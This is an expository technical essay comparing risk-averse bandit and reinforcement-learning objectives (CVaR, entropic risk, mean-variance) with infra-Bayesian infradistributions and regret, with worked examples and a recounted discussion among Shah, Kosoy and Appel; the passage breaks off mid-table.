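# Risk-averse bandits and reinforcement learning compared with infra-Bayesian regret

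## Bandits, risk measures and infradistributions: the definitions needed

Regret is the standard measure of how much a learning agent loses by not knowing its environment in advance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given what has happened so far, and regret is the value that the best policy in a stated comparison class would have obtained, minus the value the learner obtained. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards which actions to take, "value" usually means expected reward. But expected reward can be high even when rare outcomes are disastrous, and defining it requires a probability distribution over everything that might happen.

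Risk-averse reinforcement learning and infra-Bayesianism both replace the average with something more cautious. Risk-averse reinforcement learning borrows its tools from mathematical finance. Its agent faces ordinary chance and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, concerns agents whose hypotheses describe the world only in part. Such an agent guards against every possibility its hypotheses leave open. Both approaches can be expressed mathematically as a worst case over probability distributions, which raises the question of whether a guarantee proved for one kind of agent also holds for the other. The answer depends on how each field defines value and regret.

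### Bandits, decision processes and ordinary regret

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest model of learning by acting. On each of T rounds the learner pulls one of K arms and receives a random reward. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, which the learner does not know, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. Write $\mu^*$ for the mean reward of the best arm and $r_t$ for the reward in round t. The expected regret is

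$$R(T) = T\mu^* - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The regret R(T) compares the learner's reward over T rounds with that of someone who knew the distributions and always pulled the best arm. The learner counts as learning if R(T) grows more slowly than T, because its average regret per round then tends to zero.

A family of algorithms called UCB (upper confidence bound) achieves this by optimism. The learner scores each arm by its average reward plus a bonus that shrinks the more the arm is pulled, then pulls the arm with the highest score. Either the score was accurate and the arm is good, or it was too high and the pull helps to correct it. For rewards between −1 and 1, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives a regret bound of $8\sqrt{KT\ln T}+3K$ for UCB. A slightly different algorithm removes the logarithm, which gives the standard rate of $\sqrt{KT}$. No algorithm can improve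 on this rate by more than a constant factor, because for every policy and every T there is a bandit on which the regret is at least $\sqrt{KT}/10$. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 316, or 0.03 per round, before constants.

The square root arises because a learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² pulls to tell apart two arms whose means differ by Δ. If it spreads T pulls over K arms, each arm gets T/K of them, and differences smaller than about √(K/T) go undetected. An error of that size in every round adds up to T·√(K/T) = √(KT). This is the worst case over bandits, with the difference between arms chosen according to the horizon T. For a fixed bandit whose best arm has a mean g above the next best, UCB does much better in the long run, and Kosoy's bound is $16K\ln T/g+3K$.

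An episodic Markov decision process (MDP) extends the bandit by letting an action affect later rewards through the state. It has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. At each step the learner sees the current state and picks an action, which together determine the distributions of the reward and the next state. After H steps the process returns to its starting state. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) uses this model and treats the bandit as the case S = H = 1. Ordinary regret over T episodes is the sum over episodes of the best policy's expected total reward minus that of the policy the learner used. When the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the standard rate over many episodes is √(SAT), up to logarithms.

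Because the learner returns to the starting state after each episode, a mistake can ruin at most one episode, and the learner gets T fresh attempts.

### Replacing the mean by a cautious value

A risk functional U gives a random reward X a single cautious value, usually below its mean. Finance texts mostly use the opposite sign, ρ = −U, and read ρ(X) as the capital a bank must set aside to make the position X acceptable. With rewards it is easier to keep U, which goes by the name of monetary utility function in *Risk measures with the CxLS property* (2014). Then −U is a *convex risk measure* if U satisfies three axioms:

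- Monotonicity: if X is at least as large as Y in every outcome, then U(X) ≥ U(Y).
- Cash-additivity: U(X + c) = U(X) + c for every sure amount c.
- Concavity: U(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≥ λU(X) + (1−λ)U(Y) for λ between 0 and 1.

A usual further condition is the normalisation U(0) = 0. Concavity expresses the idea that diversification should not hurt. Value at Risk, long the industry standard, is not concave. In reward form it is a low quantile. Suppose two independent bets each lose 1 with probability 0.04. Each has a 5% quantile of 0. Half a share in each bet loses something with probability 0.078, so its 5% quantile is −0.5, which is worse than that of either bet alone.

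A convex risk measure is *coherent* if U also scales, so that U(λX) = λU(X) for every λ ≥ 0. Philippe Artzner and colleagues developed the coherent case first, in 1999. Several researchers then extended the theory to the convex case, including Föllmer and Schied (2002) in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*. In their survey *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, Föllmer and Weber (2015) give a reason for dropping the scaling axiom: under it, a position that is acceptable at one size stays acceptable at a million times that size.

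### The dual formula

Every U that satisfies the three axioms, together with a mild continuity condition when there are infinitely many outcomes, has the form

$$U(X) = \min_{Q}\,\{E_Q[X] + \alpha(Q)\}.$$

Here Q ranges over probability distributions, $E_Q$ is the mean under Q, and α is a penalty function with values from 0 to infinity. One can picture an opponent, nature, who picks Q to hurt the learner but must compensate the learner by α(Q).

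Because U is concave, it is the minimum of the affine functions (linear plus a constant) that lie above it. Monotonicity rules out negative weights on outcomes in the linear part. Cash-additivity forces the weights to sum to one, because otherwise adding c to the reward would not add exactly c to the value. The weights therefore form a probability distribution Q, and the constant is α(Q), the largest value of U(X) − E_Q[X] over all rewards X. Conversely, any minimum of this form satisfies the axioms.

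If U is coherent, multiplying X by a positive λ also multiplies U(X) − E_Q[X] by λ. If that difference is positive for some X, it can therefore grow without limit, so α(Q) is either zero or infinite. Nature can then choose any distribution in a fixed set without penalty, but none outside it. In the general convex case, Föllmer and Weber describe the distributions as models that one takes more or less seriously, depending on the penalty. The formula allows Q to be interpreted either as a distorted view of known chances or as a rival theory of the world.

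### CVaR

Two risk functionals recur in the learning literature. To illustrate them, let X be a reward that is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.8.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ is the mean reward over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. For τ = 1/2, the worst half of the probability consists of the 0.2 on which X is 0 and another 0.3 on which X is 1, so the CVaR is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. At τ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as τ shrinks to zero it approaches the worst possible reward.

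CVaR is coherent. Hamel (2018), in *Monetary Measures of Risk*, gives its dual form, which in rewards reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \min\Big\{E_Q[X] : \frac{dQ}{dP} \le \frac{1}{\tau}\Big\},$$

where P is the actual distribution and dQ/dP is the factor by which Q multiplies the probability of an outcome. Nature may make any outcome up to 1/τ times likelier, and it does the most damage by spending this allowance on the worst outcomes first. In the example it can at most double the chance of a zero, from 0.2 to 0.4, which again gives 0.6.

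There is also a formula with a maximum in it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \max_{b}\Big\{b - \frac{1}{\tau}E[(b-X)^+]\Big\}.$$

The term (b−X)⁺ is the shortfall of X below a target b, or zero if X meets the target. As b rises, the expression changes at rate 1 − P(X < b)/τ, so it increases until the probability of missing the target reaches τ. The best b is therefore the τ-quantile of X. For the example reward at τ = 1/2, the expression equals 0.6b for b between 0 and 1 and 1.6 − b above that, so it peaks at 0.6 when b = 1. This form is convenient for algorithms because, once b is fixed, a learner only has to estimate an ordinary expectation from samples.

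A third common description, the mean of X given that X is at or below its τ-quantile, is not always right. Wang and colleagues point out that it is exact when X has a continuous distribution. In this example, the median is 1 and every outcome is at or below 1, so the conditional mean is 0.8 instead of 0.6.

### Entropic risk

Entropic risk with parameter β > 0 gives X the value

$$U_\beta(X) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log E[e^{-\beta X}].$$

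This is the sure amount that an agent with exponential utility −e^(−βx) would accept in exchange for the gamble. A larger β makes the agent more cautious, so the value tends to the mean as β goes to zero and to the worst outcome as β grows. For the example reward, it is about 0.705 at β = 1, 0.588 at β = 2 and 0.161 at β = 10.

Its dual form has a penalty in place of a hard limit:

$$U_\beta(X) = \min_Q\Big\{E_Q[X] + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Big\}.$$

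KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence or relative entropy, is the mean of log(dQ/dP) under Q. It is zero when Q = P and grows as Q moves away. The identity appears in this reward form in *Incomplete stochastic equilibria for dynamic monetary utility* (2015), with a risk tolerance δ where β has been replaced by 1/δ. A direct proof takes one step. Let Q* be the distribution that reweights each outcome in proportion to e^(−βX). Writing out the logarithms shows that, for every Q,

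$$E_Q[X] + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = U_\beta(X) + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*),$$

and the last term is smallest, namely zero, at Q = Q*.

At β = 1 this worst-case distribution puts probability 0.405 on a reward of zero, almost the same as the 0.4 under CVaR at τ = 1/2. The entropic value is 0.705, however, while CVaR is 0.6. The mean under Q* is 0.595, and the penalty adds the other 0.109. CVaR limits how far nature can distort the distribution but adds no penalty within that limit, while entropic risk adds a penalty for any distortion.

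Entropic risk is convex but not coherent. Doubling the example reward raises its value at β = 1 from 0.705 to only 1.177. An agent that uses entropic risk becomes more cautious, relative to the size of the bet, as the stakes rise, so the unit used to measure rewards matters. Föllmer and Weber note that the entropic value of a sum of independent rewards is the sum of their values, a convenient property that CVaR lacks.

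### Why mean minus variance does not qualify

For small β, entropic risk is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. Portfolio theory has used this simpler expression directly since Harry Markowitz's work in the 1950s. The expression is cash-additive but not monotone.

A free ticket pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 9, so an agent that values payoffs by E − Var/2 values it at 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. Having no ticket is worth 0, so the agent would turn the ticket down, and would even pay up to 3.5 to avoid it, although it can't lose money by taking it. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) gives a less extreme example using E − Var. Four equally likely payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are worth 1.25, but raising the top payoff from 4 to 5 lowers the value to 0.5625, because variance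 penalises payoffs above the mean as well as those below it.

With value E − (θ/2)Var, the same paper locates the trouble in rewards that can exceed their own mean by more than 1/θ. Below that threshold the rule is monotone. The example reward exceeds its mean by at most 0.2, so at θ = 1 its mean-variance value of 0.72 is unobjectionable. Maccheroni and colleagues also find the smallest monotone functional that agrees with mean-variance wherever mean-variance behaves:

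$$V_\theta(X) = \min_Q\Big\{E_Q[X] + \frac{1}{2\theta}\Big(E_P\Big[\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big)^2\Big] - 1\Big)\Big\}.$$

This is the dual formula with a quadratic penalty. For the free ticket at θ = 1, nature sets the chance of winning to zero and incurs a penalty of 1/18, so the ticket's value is about 0.056, which is very cautious but positive. The repair matters for learning because, under plain mean-variance, a learner would have lower regret if it avoided an arm that is never worse than the alternative.

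### Credal sets

Each example so far has had a reference distribution P, but infra-Bayesianism starts without one. Its basic object is the credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, none of which gets more weight than another. The agent values each action by its lowest mean reward over the set and picks the action with the highest value.

Kosoy illustrates the rule with Daniel Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls; another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People tend to value a $100 bet on red, or on black, less when the ball comes from the unknown urn. No single probability of red explains this, because the two bets on the unknown urn would then be worth $100 together, as they are for the known urn. A credal set explains it by letting the probability of red lie anywhere between 1/2 − t and 1/2 + t, so that each bet on the unknown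 urn is worth 100(1/2 − t) dollars, while each bet on the known urn is worth $50.

Requiring the set to be convex loses no generality, because adding mixtures of its distributions never changes the lowest mean. Randomising can help such an agent, however. If it flips a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, its chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, and its worst-case mean rises to $50.

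### Infradistributions

Credal sets cause problems when the agent observes something. Suppose a hypothesis's credal set consists of two distributions and their mixtures. Under the first distribution, a lamp always lights, and a gamble then pays 1 with probability 0.8. Under the second, the lamp lights with probability 0.5, and the gamble then pays 1 with probability 0.2. If the lamp stays dark, the agent gets 1. Once the lamp lights, the agent can take 0.5 for certain instead of the gamble.

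Before it sees whether the lamp lights, the agent should plan to keep the gamble. Its mean reward is then 0.8 under the first distribution and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 under the second, so the worst case is 0.6. A plan to swap has a worst case of 0.5. If the lamp then lights and the agent conditions each distribution separately, the gamble pays with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The worst case for keeping the gamble is now 0.2, so the agent swaps, abandoning a good plan that already took into account that the lamp might light.

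Infra-Bayesianism fixes this by keeping the information that conditioning discards. An *a-measure* is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure, which assigns outcomes non-negative weights that need not add up to one, and b ≥ 0 is a constant reward. Its value for a reward function f is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the weighted sum (or integral) of f. After the lamp lights, the first distribution becomes (ν₁, 0), where ν₁ gives the gamble its 0.8 chance. The second becomes (½ν₂, ½), which puts half the weight on the 0.2 chance and adds the half unit of reward from the branch in which the lamp stayed dark. The gamble is now worth the smaller of 0.8 and 0.1 + 0.5, which is 0.6 as before, and the agent sticks to its plan.

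An *infradistribution* is a closed convex set of a-measures that also contains (m, b′) whenever it contains (m, b) and b′ > b, and whose measures have bounded total weight. (Infinite outcome spaces need a further compactness condition.) It values a reward function at

$$h(f) = \min_{(m,b)} \{m(f) + b\},$$

with the normalisation h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Only the minimal pairs matter, those whose b cannot go any lower without leaving the set. If an update breaks the normalisation, one shifts and rescales the set to restore it. Had the dark branch paid 0 instead of 1 in the lamp example, both constants would be zero and the rescaled set would contain the pairs (2ν₁, 0) and (ν₂, 0), one of them with a total weight of 2.

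The same infradistribution can also be described as a functional h that is monotone, concave, suitably continuous and normalised. The argument behind the dual formula links the two descriptions, but here it is used without the cash-additivity axiom. Without that axiom the weights need not sum to one, so the linear parts are general measures instead of probability distributions.

An infradistribution is *crisp* if it is just a credal set, so that every minimal pair is a probability distribution with b = 0. It is *non-crisp* if constants or rescaled measures also matter. The lamp example began with a crisp belief and ended with a non-crisp one, so an agent cannot always keep to credal sets even if it starts there. The non-crisp case covers several different things:

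| Infradistribution | Minimal pairs (m, b) | Property of h, for a ≥ 0 and constant c | Risk-measure counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | total weight 1, b = 0 | h(af + c) = a·h(f) + c | coherent |
| Cash-additive | total weight 1, any b ≥ 0 | h(f + c) = h(f) + c | convex |
| Homogeneous | any weight, b = 0 | h(af) = a·h(f) | none, unless crisp |
| General | any weight, any b ≥ 0 | monotone and concave | none, unless cash-additive |

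In the cash-additive row, every minimal pair consists of a probability distribution Q and a constant α(Q). Then h(f) is the minimum over Q of E_Q[f] + α(Q), which is the dual formula for convex risk measures. On a finite set of outcomes, the two definitions give the same functionals. CVaR at τ = 1/2, applied to the example reward, is the crisp infradistribution in which the probability of reward 1 lies between 0.6 and 1. Entropic risk is the non-crisp infradistribution consisting of all pairs (Q, b) with b at least KL(Q‖P)/β.

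In a learning problem, the agent does not know which infradistribution it faces. In Kosoy's imprecise bandits, each arm has an unknown credal set, and nature may pick a different distribution from that set on every round. Infra-regret measures how far the learner's worst-case value falls below the best worst-case value attainable under the true hypothesis.

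## Risk aversion about outcomes and caution about hypotheses

An agent may value the example reward at 0.6, although its mean is 0.8, because it believes that the reward is 1 with probability exactly 0.8 and gives extra weight to the failures. Or it may believe only that this probability is at least 0.6. In both cases, the dual formula gives 0.6 as the minimum over the same set of distributions. The two agents differ in what they expect to observe and in what they can infer from the 0.6 about their future rewards.

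### One coin, two readings

On the risk reading, rewards come from the reference distribution P, and the worst-case Q is used only to calculate a value. Suppose a learner that uses CVaR at τ = 1/2 pulls the arm 10,000 times. It sees about 8,000 successes, with a standard deviation of 40. To estimate the CVaR, it sorts the rewards and averages the lower half, which contains about 2,000 zeros and 3,000 ones. It therefore reports about 0.6, even though it collected about 0.8 per round.

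On the ambiguity reading, nature may actually use Q. Kosoy treats an imprecise bandit as a zero-sum game against nature and measures regret against the value of that game. For the coin, nature may choose any success rate from 0.6 to 1 in each round. The rate might be 0.6 for a thousand rounds and 0.95 for the next thousand, or it might fall whenever the learner has just done well. The 0.6 is now a lower bound on the learner's mean reward, so over 10,000 rounds it can count on about 6,000, less a chance fluctuation of perhaps a hundred. If nature uses 0.8 throughout, the learner collects about 8,000 and never needs to find out whether nature could have used a lower rate.

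Mixing the two readings applies caution twice. Suppose nature uses a success rate of 0.6 in every round and the learner applies CVaR to the rewards it sees. The lower half of those rewards contains 4,000 zeros and 1,000 ones, so the learner reports 0.2, although 0.6 was already the worst case.

The two agents also respond differently to evidence. At first, both accept a sure 0.7 in place of the coin. If both then watch a million tosses with a steady 80% success rate, the risk-averse agent still prefers the sure 0.7, because it already knew the odds. The other agent may switch to the coin, provided one of its hypotheses is that the success rate is always 0.8.

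### What Ellsberg's urns reveal

We can distinguish the two kinds of caution from a pattern of choices, but not from a single valuation. The economics teaching site EconPort describes a one-urn version of Ellsberg's thought experiment. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, black and yellow in unknown proportion, and a winning bet pays $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. Given a choice between two-colour bets, many also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

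No single prior fits both preferences. Let b be the probability of black. Preferring red to black requires b < 1/3. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b > 1/3, because the first wins with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1 − b.

Adding risk aversion to a single prior does not help. All four bets pay either $100 or nothing, so a monotone risk functional that depends only on the distribution of the reward can never strictly prefer the bet with the lower chance of winning. This holds for CVaR at every τ and for entropic risk at every β. A credal set does fit the choices. If b can lie anywhere between 1/3 − t and 1/3 + t, the bets have these worst-case values in dollars:

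| Bet | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| Red | 100 × 1/3 |
| Black | 100 × (1/3 − t) |
| Red or yellow | 100 × (2/3 − t) |
| Black or yellow | 100 × 2/3 |

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that one cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately, though the behaviour is deliberate and orderly. On his account, people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they do not actually expect the worst. This resembles the reweighting in CVaR, but people apply it only to the black and yellow balls, whose proportions they do not know. A functional of a single distribution P cannot make this distinction, because P does not record which of its probabilities are well founded and which are guesses.

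### Should a belief encode caution?

Infradistributions can represent either kind of caution, which raises the question of whether they are beliefs at all. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked this in a comment exchange under *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel) and Vanessa (Kosoy). Filan's (2021) interview with Kosoy had already helped him understand the theory.

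Shah remarked that nothing seemed to force an agent to reason about the worst case, and that risk aversion, the obvious justification, looks rather different in humans. Kosoy answered that the purpose of worst-case reasoning is to obtain guarantees. If a class of hypotheses is learnable, meaning that one learner's average regret tends to zero whichever hypothesis is true, then in the long run the agent obtains at least the value that the true hypothesis guarantees. Best-case reasoning offers no comparable guarantee. She added that risk aversion might not be so different from worst-case reasoning, because duality turns infradistributions into concave functionals, which are a general way of expressing risk aversion.

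Shah objected that beliefs should reflect reality, which might conflict with the agent's preference for caution. He imagined a sequence of bits in which the even bits come from a fair coin and the odd bits come from another agent, which one cannot model but suspects of slightly favouring 1. A risk-averse gambler would make a small bet on 1, while someone who took their ignorance seriously might hold a credal set for the odd bits and never bet on them.

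Kosoy replied that an agent with crisp beliefs should never make a small bet. With a crisp infradistribution and utility linear in money, the value of staking x on a given side is the starting sum plus x times a constant, so the best stake is either everything or nothing. At even odds, the agent should bet nothing if the probability of 1 lies between 0.45 and 0.65, and everything if it lies between 0.51 and 0.59. Under entropic risk, which is non-crisp, the best stake can fall in between. With a reference probability of 0.55 and β = 1, it is ½ log(0.55/0.45), about 0.10.

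Her own example used a different non-crisp belief. The outcome is 0 or 1, and the minimal pairs are the mixtures of two measures, one with weight 3 on outcome 0 and the other with weight 1 on outcome 1. The agent has half a dollar and can bet at even odds. If it stakes x on outcome 1, its value is

$$\min\{\,3(\tfrac12 - x),\ \tfrac12 + x\,\}.$$

As x rises, the first term falls and the second grows. They are equal at x = 1/4, so the agent bets a quarter of a dollar and the value is 3/4. No convex risk measure gives this functional, because the measures that define it do not all have total weight one. As a result, the best stake is always half of the agent's money, whereas under entropic risk it does not depend on how much the agent has.

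Shah was not satisfied and asked what in reality determines the set of measures, since the set in the example seemed to have been chosen to rationalise a behaviour already picked.

### Testing the two replies

Appel replied that duality can turn any monotone concave functional into a set of measures. One can therefore interpret all risk aversion as radical uncertainty about some part of the environment, plus the assumption that this part will turn out as badly as possible. An agent has several hypotheses, and only some of them leave the odd bits entirely open, so it might occasionally bet on those bits and stop if it kept losing.

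The mathematical claim is correct, and the resulting belief need not be false. An agent that knows the coin succeeds 80% of the time can truthfully say that the rate lies between 0.6 and 1, but this is less than it knows. Appel's point about several hypotheses shows why this matters. If the agent's class also contains the hypothesis that the rate is exactly 0.8, the agent can learn to rely on that sharper hypothesis and lose its aversion to a known risk. To keep the aversion, one would have to remove the precise hypotheses from the class.

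Even that would not be enough. Suppose the class contains, for every reference probability p, only the credal set around p given by CVaR at τ = 1/2. This set is the interval from 0.6 to 1 for p = 0.8, and from 0.8 to 1 for p = 0.9. A steady 80% of successes is consistent with both hypotheses, and the second guarantees a value of 0.8. A risk-averse learner infers a value of 0.6 from the same data. Appel's reading therefore explains a single valuation but does not turn a risk-averse learner into an infra-Bayesian one.

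Kosoy answered by explaining what a non-crisp belief means. A crisp belief is the claim that the true distribution is in a given set. The agent has a lower bound on its expected reward if the claim is true, and no guarantee otherwise. With a non-crisp belief, the lower bound varies with the true distribution. Kosoy called such beliefs fuzzy properties of the distribution, which hold to a degree, and said that one can formally define the degree of membership for some families, including the homogeneous and the cash-additive.

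In the cash-additive case the bound follows directly from the dual formula. Because U(X) is a minimum over all Q, each particular Q satisfies

$$E_Q[X] \ge U(X) - \alpha(Q).$$

The penalty α(Q) is the amount by which the guarantee weakens if Q turns out to be the true distribution. For the coin with reference probability 0.8, the guarantees are:

| Success rate nature uses | Bound from CVaR, τ = 1/2 | Bound from entropic risk, β = 1 |
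|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.705 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.481 |
| 0.3 | none | 0.122 |

So a non-crisp belief makes a claim about the world, which is a good answer to half of Shah's question. The other half is where the penalties come from, and that varies. Sometimes they reflect facts. The weights in Kosoy's betting example could arise from an ordinary credal set with two extreme hypotheses. Under one, the agent receives the half dollar and the chance to bet with probability 0.9, and the outcome is then 0. Under the other, it receives them with probability 0.3, and the outcome is then 1. Under both, it otherwise gets nothing. Once the offer arrives, the update described earlier leaves weights of 0.9 and 0.3, which rescale to 3 and 1. Betting a quarter is the plan that was best before the offer.

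In entropic risk with a taste-based β, by contrast, β describes how much the agent minds bad outcomes, so no record of coin tosses, however long, could show that β is 1 and not 2. Shah's objection stands for penalties of this kind. They can also make learning fail when nature incurs them in every round.

### Which risk objectives are hypotheses

Whatever the origin of the caution, a risk objective can serve as a hypothesis only if it has the form of an infradistribution. CVaR has this form and is crisp. Entropic risk also has it but is non-crisp, and its KL penalty gives it a convenient recursion over time. Mean-variance doesn't have this form because it isn't monotone.

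In its dual form, the mean minus θ/2 times the variance is a minimum with a quadratic penalty, but only if nature can use negative weights. For the free ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1, the minimising weights at θ = 1 are −0.8 on winning and 1.8 on not winning. Their weighted mean is −8, and adding the penalty of 4.5 gives the value of −3.5 found earlier. These weights don't correspond to any hypothesis about the world, because a probability can't be negative. The repaired version from Maccheroni and colleagues forbids negative weights, which makes it a legitimate non-crisp infradistribution.

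| Objective | Type of infradistribution | What nature may do |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | crisp | multiply probabilities by up to 1/τ, without penalty |
| Entropic risk | non-crisp, cash-additive | reweight freely, with penalty KL/β |
| Monotone mean-variance | non-crisp, cash-additive | reweight freely, with a quadratic penalty |
| Mean-variance | none: not monotone | would need negative weights |
| Value at Risk | none: not concave | no penalty function reproduces it |

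### CVaR as a budget for misfortune

The table treats the reward as a single random number. A hypothesis in reinforcement learning has to describe an environment that unfolds step by step and responds to actions. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, showed how to read the CVaR of an episode's total reward in this way. (They worked with costs, so their minimum is a maximum.)

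Fix a deterministic policy and an episode of H steps, and let P be the distribution over trajectories. At step t nature may multiply the probability of each possible next state by a factor δ_t, which can depend on everything that has happened so far, as long as the new probabilities still sum to one. Along every complete trajectory the factors must satisfy

$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_H \le \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

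The lowest mean total reward that nature can force under this constraint is the CVaR at level τ. To prove this, let Q be the trajectory distribution that nature's changes produce. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities, so the product of the factors is dQ/dP. If nature stays within the budget, then dQ/dP ≤ 1/τ, so the dual form of CVaR allows Q.

Conversely, take any Q with dQ/dP ≤ 1/τ. Let δ_t be the probability of the next state given the history under Q, divided by the same probability under P (and let δ_t = 1 after histories with probability zero under Q). The product of these factors is dQ/dP, so they stay within the budget. The two sets of distributions are therefore the same, and so the minima are equal.

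The same hypothesis works for every deterministic policy, because nature can leave the probabilities unchanged after any action the policy would not take. This never exceeds the budget, because the product up to a given point is an average of the complete products that can follow it, so it is also at most 1/τ. Randomised policies are an exception, because CVaR also reweights the agent's own random choices, which nature cannot change in a hypothesis about the environment.

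Two tosses of the 0.8 coin at τ = 1/2 illustrate the budget. Nature starts with a factor of 2 and uses it to double the chance that the first toss fails, from 0.2 to 0.4. If the first toss fails, the budget is used up and the second toss fails with the normal probability of 0.2. If the first toss succeeds, an outcome whose probability fell from 0.8 to 0.6, a factor of 0.75, the remaining budget is 2/0.75 = 8/3. Nature then raises the chance that the second toss fails from 0.2 to 0.533. The mean total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which agrees with a direct calculation from the worst half of the distribution.

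To do this, nature must be able to base its later choices on the first toss. Chow and colleagues define each factor as a function of the current and next states only, but their proof minimises over all reweightings of whole trajectories, which is a larger set. If both outcomes of the first toss lead to the same state before the second toss, and the factors depend only on the current and next states, nature can lower the mean total only to 1.4. The result requires history-dependent factors, as in the proof above.

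*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) calls 1/τ a perturbation budget. Because the budget covers the whole episode, the hypothesis is much milder than the imprecise bandit with the same coin. Over 100 tosses, the CVaR of the total at τ = 1/2 is about 76.8, whereas a nature that could choose a success rate of 0.6 on every toss could reduce the mean total to 60.

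The budget only allows probabilities to be multiplied, so it cannot raise a probability of zero. The hypothesis therefore never covers events that the reference model excludes. For this reason, the theorem does not explain the results of an experiment in which Chow and colleagues planned routes on a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles. They computed one route for the ordinary mean and another for CVaR at τ = 0.11, then tested both on maps where each obstacle had moved to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5. In 400 trials the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy 5 times, and the CVaR policy's successful routes were only about 4% more costly. Under the original map, hitting an obstacle in a formerly empty cell had probability zero, so no budget could have raised it. The CVaR policy probably did well because it kept its distance from obstacles in general.

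Chow and colleagues also built a planning algorithm that uses the budget. It tracks the state and a current risk level, which is τ multiplied by all the factors used so far, and chooses the best action for each combination. In the two-toss example, the level rises to 1 after a failure, which makes CVaR the plain mean, and falls to 0.375 after a success. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this popular method can return a suboptimal policy no matter how finely one divides the risk levels.

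Godbout and Durand traced the error to the way the algorithm evaluates a policy. In that evaluation, the agent's actions depend on the risk level, so the agent would act differently if nature divided the budget differently. But the policy the agent carries out has a fixed action for each history, and the true CVaR uses the division that is worst for those fixed actions. The algorithm can therefore overestimate a policy's value. The mistake is easy to see on the risk reading, because nobody is actually dividing a budget and the agent has nothing to respond to.

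## What regret means in a risk-averse bandit

With mean rewards, it makes no difference whether one averages over single pulls, a sequence of pulls or repeated runs. A risk functional U isn't linear, so where one applies it affects how much regret a learner has, how fast that regret must grow and even which arm is best.

### Three definitions of risk regret

$U_i$ is the value of arm i's reward distribution, and $U^*$ is the highest of these values. The gap of arm i is $\Delta_i = U^* - U_i$, and $\tau_i$ is the number of times the learner pulls arm i in T rounds.

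*Gap regret* adds up the gaps of the arms the learner pulls:

$$\sum_i \Delta_i\,E[\tau_i].$$

*Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee, 2014) uses this definition for values that depend on an arm's mean and variance.

*Sequence regret* applies U to the list of rewards collected in one run, treated as a distribution that gives each reward weight 1/T. Let $\hat F^\pi$ be this distribution under policy π. The regret is

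$$T\Big(\max_{\pi'} E[U(\hat F^{\pi'})] - E[U(\hat F^{\pi})]\Big).$$

*Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2013) studies a version of this for mean-variance, comparing the learner with the best single arm. *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria* (Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi, 2018) covers a wide class of functionals. Both papers state regret per round, so the figures below are theirs multiplied by T.

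*Total-reward regret* is the highest value of U that any policy could achieve for the total reward $r_1+\dots+r_T$, minus the value the learner's policy achieves. Here U takes the total as a random variable, which would vary if the whole run were repeated.

When U is the mean, all three definitions give the ordinary regret. The mean of the list is the total divided by T, and the expected total is the sum of $\mu_i E[\tau_i]$ over the arms, whatever order the learner pulls them in.

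Variance behaves differently. Suppose one arm always pays 0, another always pays 1, and the learner wants only to minimise variance. Each arm has variance 0, so every policy has zero gap regret. The other two quantities depend on how the learner combines the arms:

| Policy | Gap regret | Expected variance within one sequence | Variance of the total over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull the same arm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
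| Alternate between the arms | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Flip a coin once, then keep that arm | 0 | 0 | T²/4 |
| Flip a coin in every round | 0 | about 1/4 | T/4 |

Alternating makes the rewards vary within the run, but the total is always T/2. A single coin flip at the start gives constant rewards and a total of either 0 or T.

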